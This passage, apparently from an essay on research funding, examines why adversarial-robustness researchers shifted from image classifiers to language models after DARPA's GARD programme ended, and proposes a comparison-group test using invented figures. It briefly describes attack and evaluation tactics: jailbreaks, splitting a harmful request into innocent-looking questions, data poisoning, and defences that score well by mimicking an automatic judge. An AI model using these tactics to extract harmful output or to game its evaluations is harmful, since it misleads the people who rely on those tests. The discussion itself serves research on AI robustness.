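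None of these studies counts image-classifier robustness separately for each year, so they don't show how far its share fell. Language models had become a much larger part of the surrounding field. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) reports that by 2024 they accounted for about 20% of papers at the three main machine-learning conferences and over 60% at language conferences. Robustness researchers who left images were leaving a field that was also growing. In *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026), seven of the ten topics that grew fastest between 2019–2021 and 2022–2024 were in computer vision.

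GARD was not responsible for the earlier boom in robustness research either. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, identified three groups of related papers on robustness, 6,154 in all. Almost none were published before 2014, and the number began to grow quickly around 2017, more than two years before GARD's first awards. Output rose quickly in both China and the United States between 2018 and 2020. Because many researchers took up adversarial examples without GARD, it is more plausible that they could leave the topic for reasons other than the programme's end.

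### What money does to scientists

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) measured how much money it takes to get medical researchers to change their subject. He studied calls from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for research on topics that the agency had chosen, much as DARPA chose GARD's. The calls offered different sums, and some were closer than others to a scientist's earlier work. Scientists were much more likely to apply when a call was close to what they already did, according to the American Economic Association, which published the paper.

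According to the abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), it took four times the usual funds, or about $1 million more a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers calls a small change of direction. Maryland's GARD award, split evenly, came to about $116,000 a year for each professor. If computer scientists responded to funding like medical researchers, neither GARD nor Open Philanthropy's similarly sized grants would have been large enough to move an established group very far.

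Yet several groups did change subject, some within a year of ChatGPT's release. The change must have been much easier for them, or something other than grant money attracted them, and probably both. A medical laboratory may need new equipment, animals and years of training to change subject, whereas Goldstein's group could download a language model and test old defences on it, using many of the same ideas. Myers's dollar figure therefore doesn't transfer to computer science, but his result about distance probably does, since jailbreaks were close to what robustness researchers already knew.

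His study also doesn't cover the end of a programme like GARD, when a professor whose grant runs out loses a reason to stay with the topic. It measures only what happens when an agency offers money for a new one. Tham (2020) comes closer to the situation of a grant ending. He followed NIH-funded laboratories whose grants were up for renewal but whose money arrived late. Over the two years around the delay, interrupted laboratories cut their spending by more than 20% in an average month and by more than 90% at the lowest point. Most of the cut was in pay, and laboratories with other grants cut less.

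DARPA had set GARD's end date years before, so professors could stop taking on students before the money ran out. Any decline would therefore have started before 2024 and been more gradual than one caused by a late renewal. But the funding also ended permanently, so the decline could last longer. Computer science departments can sometimes pay students to teach, which would reduce the effect of losing the funding.

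Tham's result suggests that losing GARD made groups smaller even if it didn't change their subject. Maryland's group was relatively well protected because it had several other funders. A professor with only a GARD award would have fared much worse, and the students she didn't admit would not show up in publication counts.

### Researchers moved to a harder problem

In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Florian Tramèr (2025) argue that even resistance to tiny changes in a picture remains "largely unsolved", and that the problems researchers have since moved to are harder to define, solve and evaluate. If researchers had left images because progress had stalled, they might have been expected to choose something easier.

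A harmful answer from a language model is harder to recognise than a classifier's wrong label, because it has no formal definition. Asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence will produce one, but reveals no new weakness. The attacker may also be far more powerful. Some researchers now try to build models that stay safe even when an attacker retrains them. That goal would make no sense for a classifier, since anyone who could retrain it could teach it wrong answers.

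The attacks are also harder to find automatically. Gradients are less useful for text than for images, and people still find better jailbreaks by hand than programs do, so a defender can't easily know whether a test included the worst case.

Results are also hard to compare. Companies update their models without announcing it, so a second team may be unable to repeat the first team's test. Automatic judges can mislead, because a defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly while missing everything the judge misses. A proper poisoning experiment would compare a model trained on poisoned data with one trained on clean data, but a single training run for a leading model can cost millions of dollars.

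Rando and colleagues also give arguments against their own view. Researchers may have moved from toy problems to real ones, which are inherently messier. Newer models are generally harder to attack than older ones. Preventing jailbreaks could even be easier than making classifiers robust, because a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas an image classifier must still output "guacamole" for pictures of guacamole. They reply that a harmful request can be split into innocent-looking questions, and that most models still fail under a determined attack even if they fail less often in ordinary use. They want more work on narrow, exactly defined problems like those in image robustness.

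If robustness is a harder problem for language models than for images, the stall in image research can explain why researchers were ready to leave images but not why they chose language models. New threats, new readers and easy publication are better candidates for explaining that choice than GARD's end date. The difficulty might even have attracted researchers, since a weak defence is easier to publish if nobody can test it properly than if Tramèr's team could break it in a few days.

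### A test with a comparison group

The end of GARD probably explains little of the shift in research topics, and perhaps more of any decline in the size of research groups. A proper estimate of its effect would compare professors who had GARD funding with similar professors who didn't. ChatGPT affected both, so subtracting the change among unfunded professors from the change among funded ones would remove ChatGPT's effect, provided both responded to it in the same way.

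1. Find the funded professors by searching acknowledgements for GARD's award numbers. The authors of the LessWrong study have published their code for detecting funders, and it could be adapted for this.
2. Match each one with an unfunded professor who published a similar number of papers on adversarial examples before GARD began, at a similar university and with similar other grants.
3. For each professor and year from 2020 to 2026, record the share of robustness papers that concern images, the total number of papers and the number of doctoral students.
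4. Compare 2022–2023 with 2025–2026, keeping professors who moved to companies or stopped publishing.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose images account for 60% of the funded professors' robustness papers before GARD ends and 25% afterwards, while the unfunded professors' share falls from 55% to 30%. The estimated effect of losing GARD is

$$(25-60)-(30-55)=-35+25=-10\text{ percentage points.}$$

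The funded group's share fell by 35 points, compared with 25 points for the group without GARD funding. Losing the programme would explain the 10-point difference, a little under a third of the funded group's fall.

Yearly figures would help to check whether funding caused the gap. If the funded and unfunded professors had already diverged in early 2023, the funded ones may simply have responded faster to ChatGPT. This is a real concern because DARPA picked strong groups, and Myers found signs that targeted calls attract more productive scientists. If the gap opened as each award approached its end, funding would be the more likely cause. Some of the professors without DARPA funding would have lost other grants in 2024, including Open Philanthropy's, which would hide part of the effect unless the matching allowed for it.

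The number of professors is the biggest obstacle. Suppose there are 30 in each group and individual changes typically differ from the group's average by 30 points. The standard error, a measure of how far chance could move the estimate, is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{30^2}{30}+\frac{30^2}{30}}\approx 7.7\text{ points.}$$

The likely range for the effect would run from a fall of about 25 points to a rise of about 5, so the test couldn't distinguish a moderate effect from none. Detecting a 10-point effect with any confidence would take about 70 professors in each group, and GARD probably didn't fund that many. Adding groups that lost NSF or Open Philanthropy robustness grants would enlarge the sample, but the test would then measure the effect of losing robustness funding in general, not GARD funding alone.
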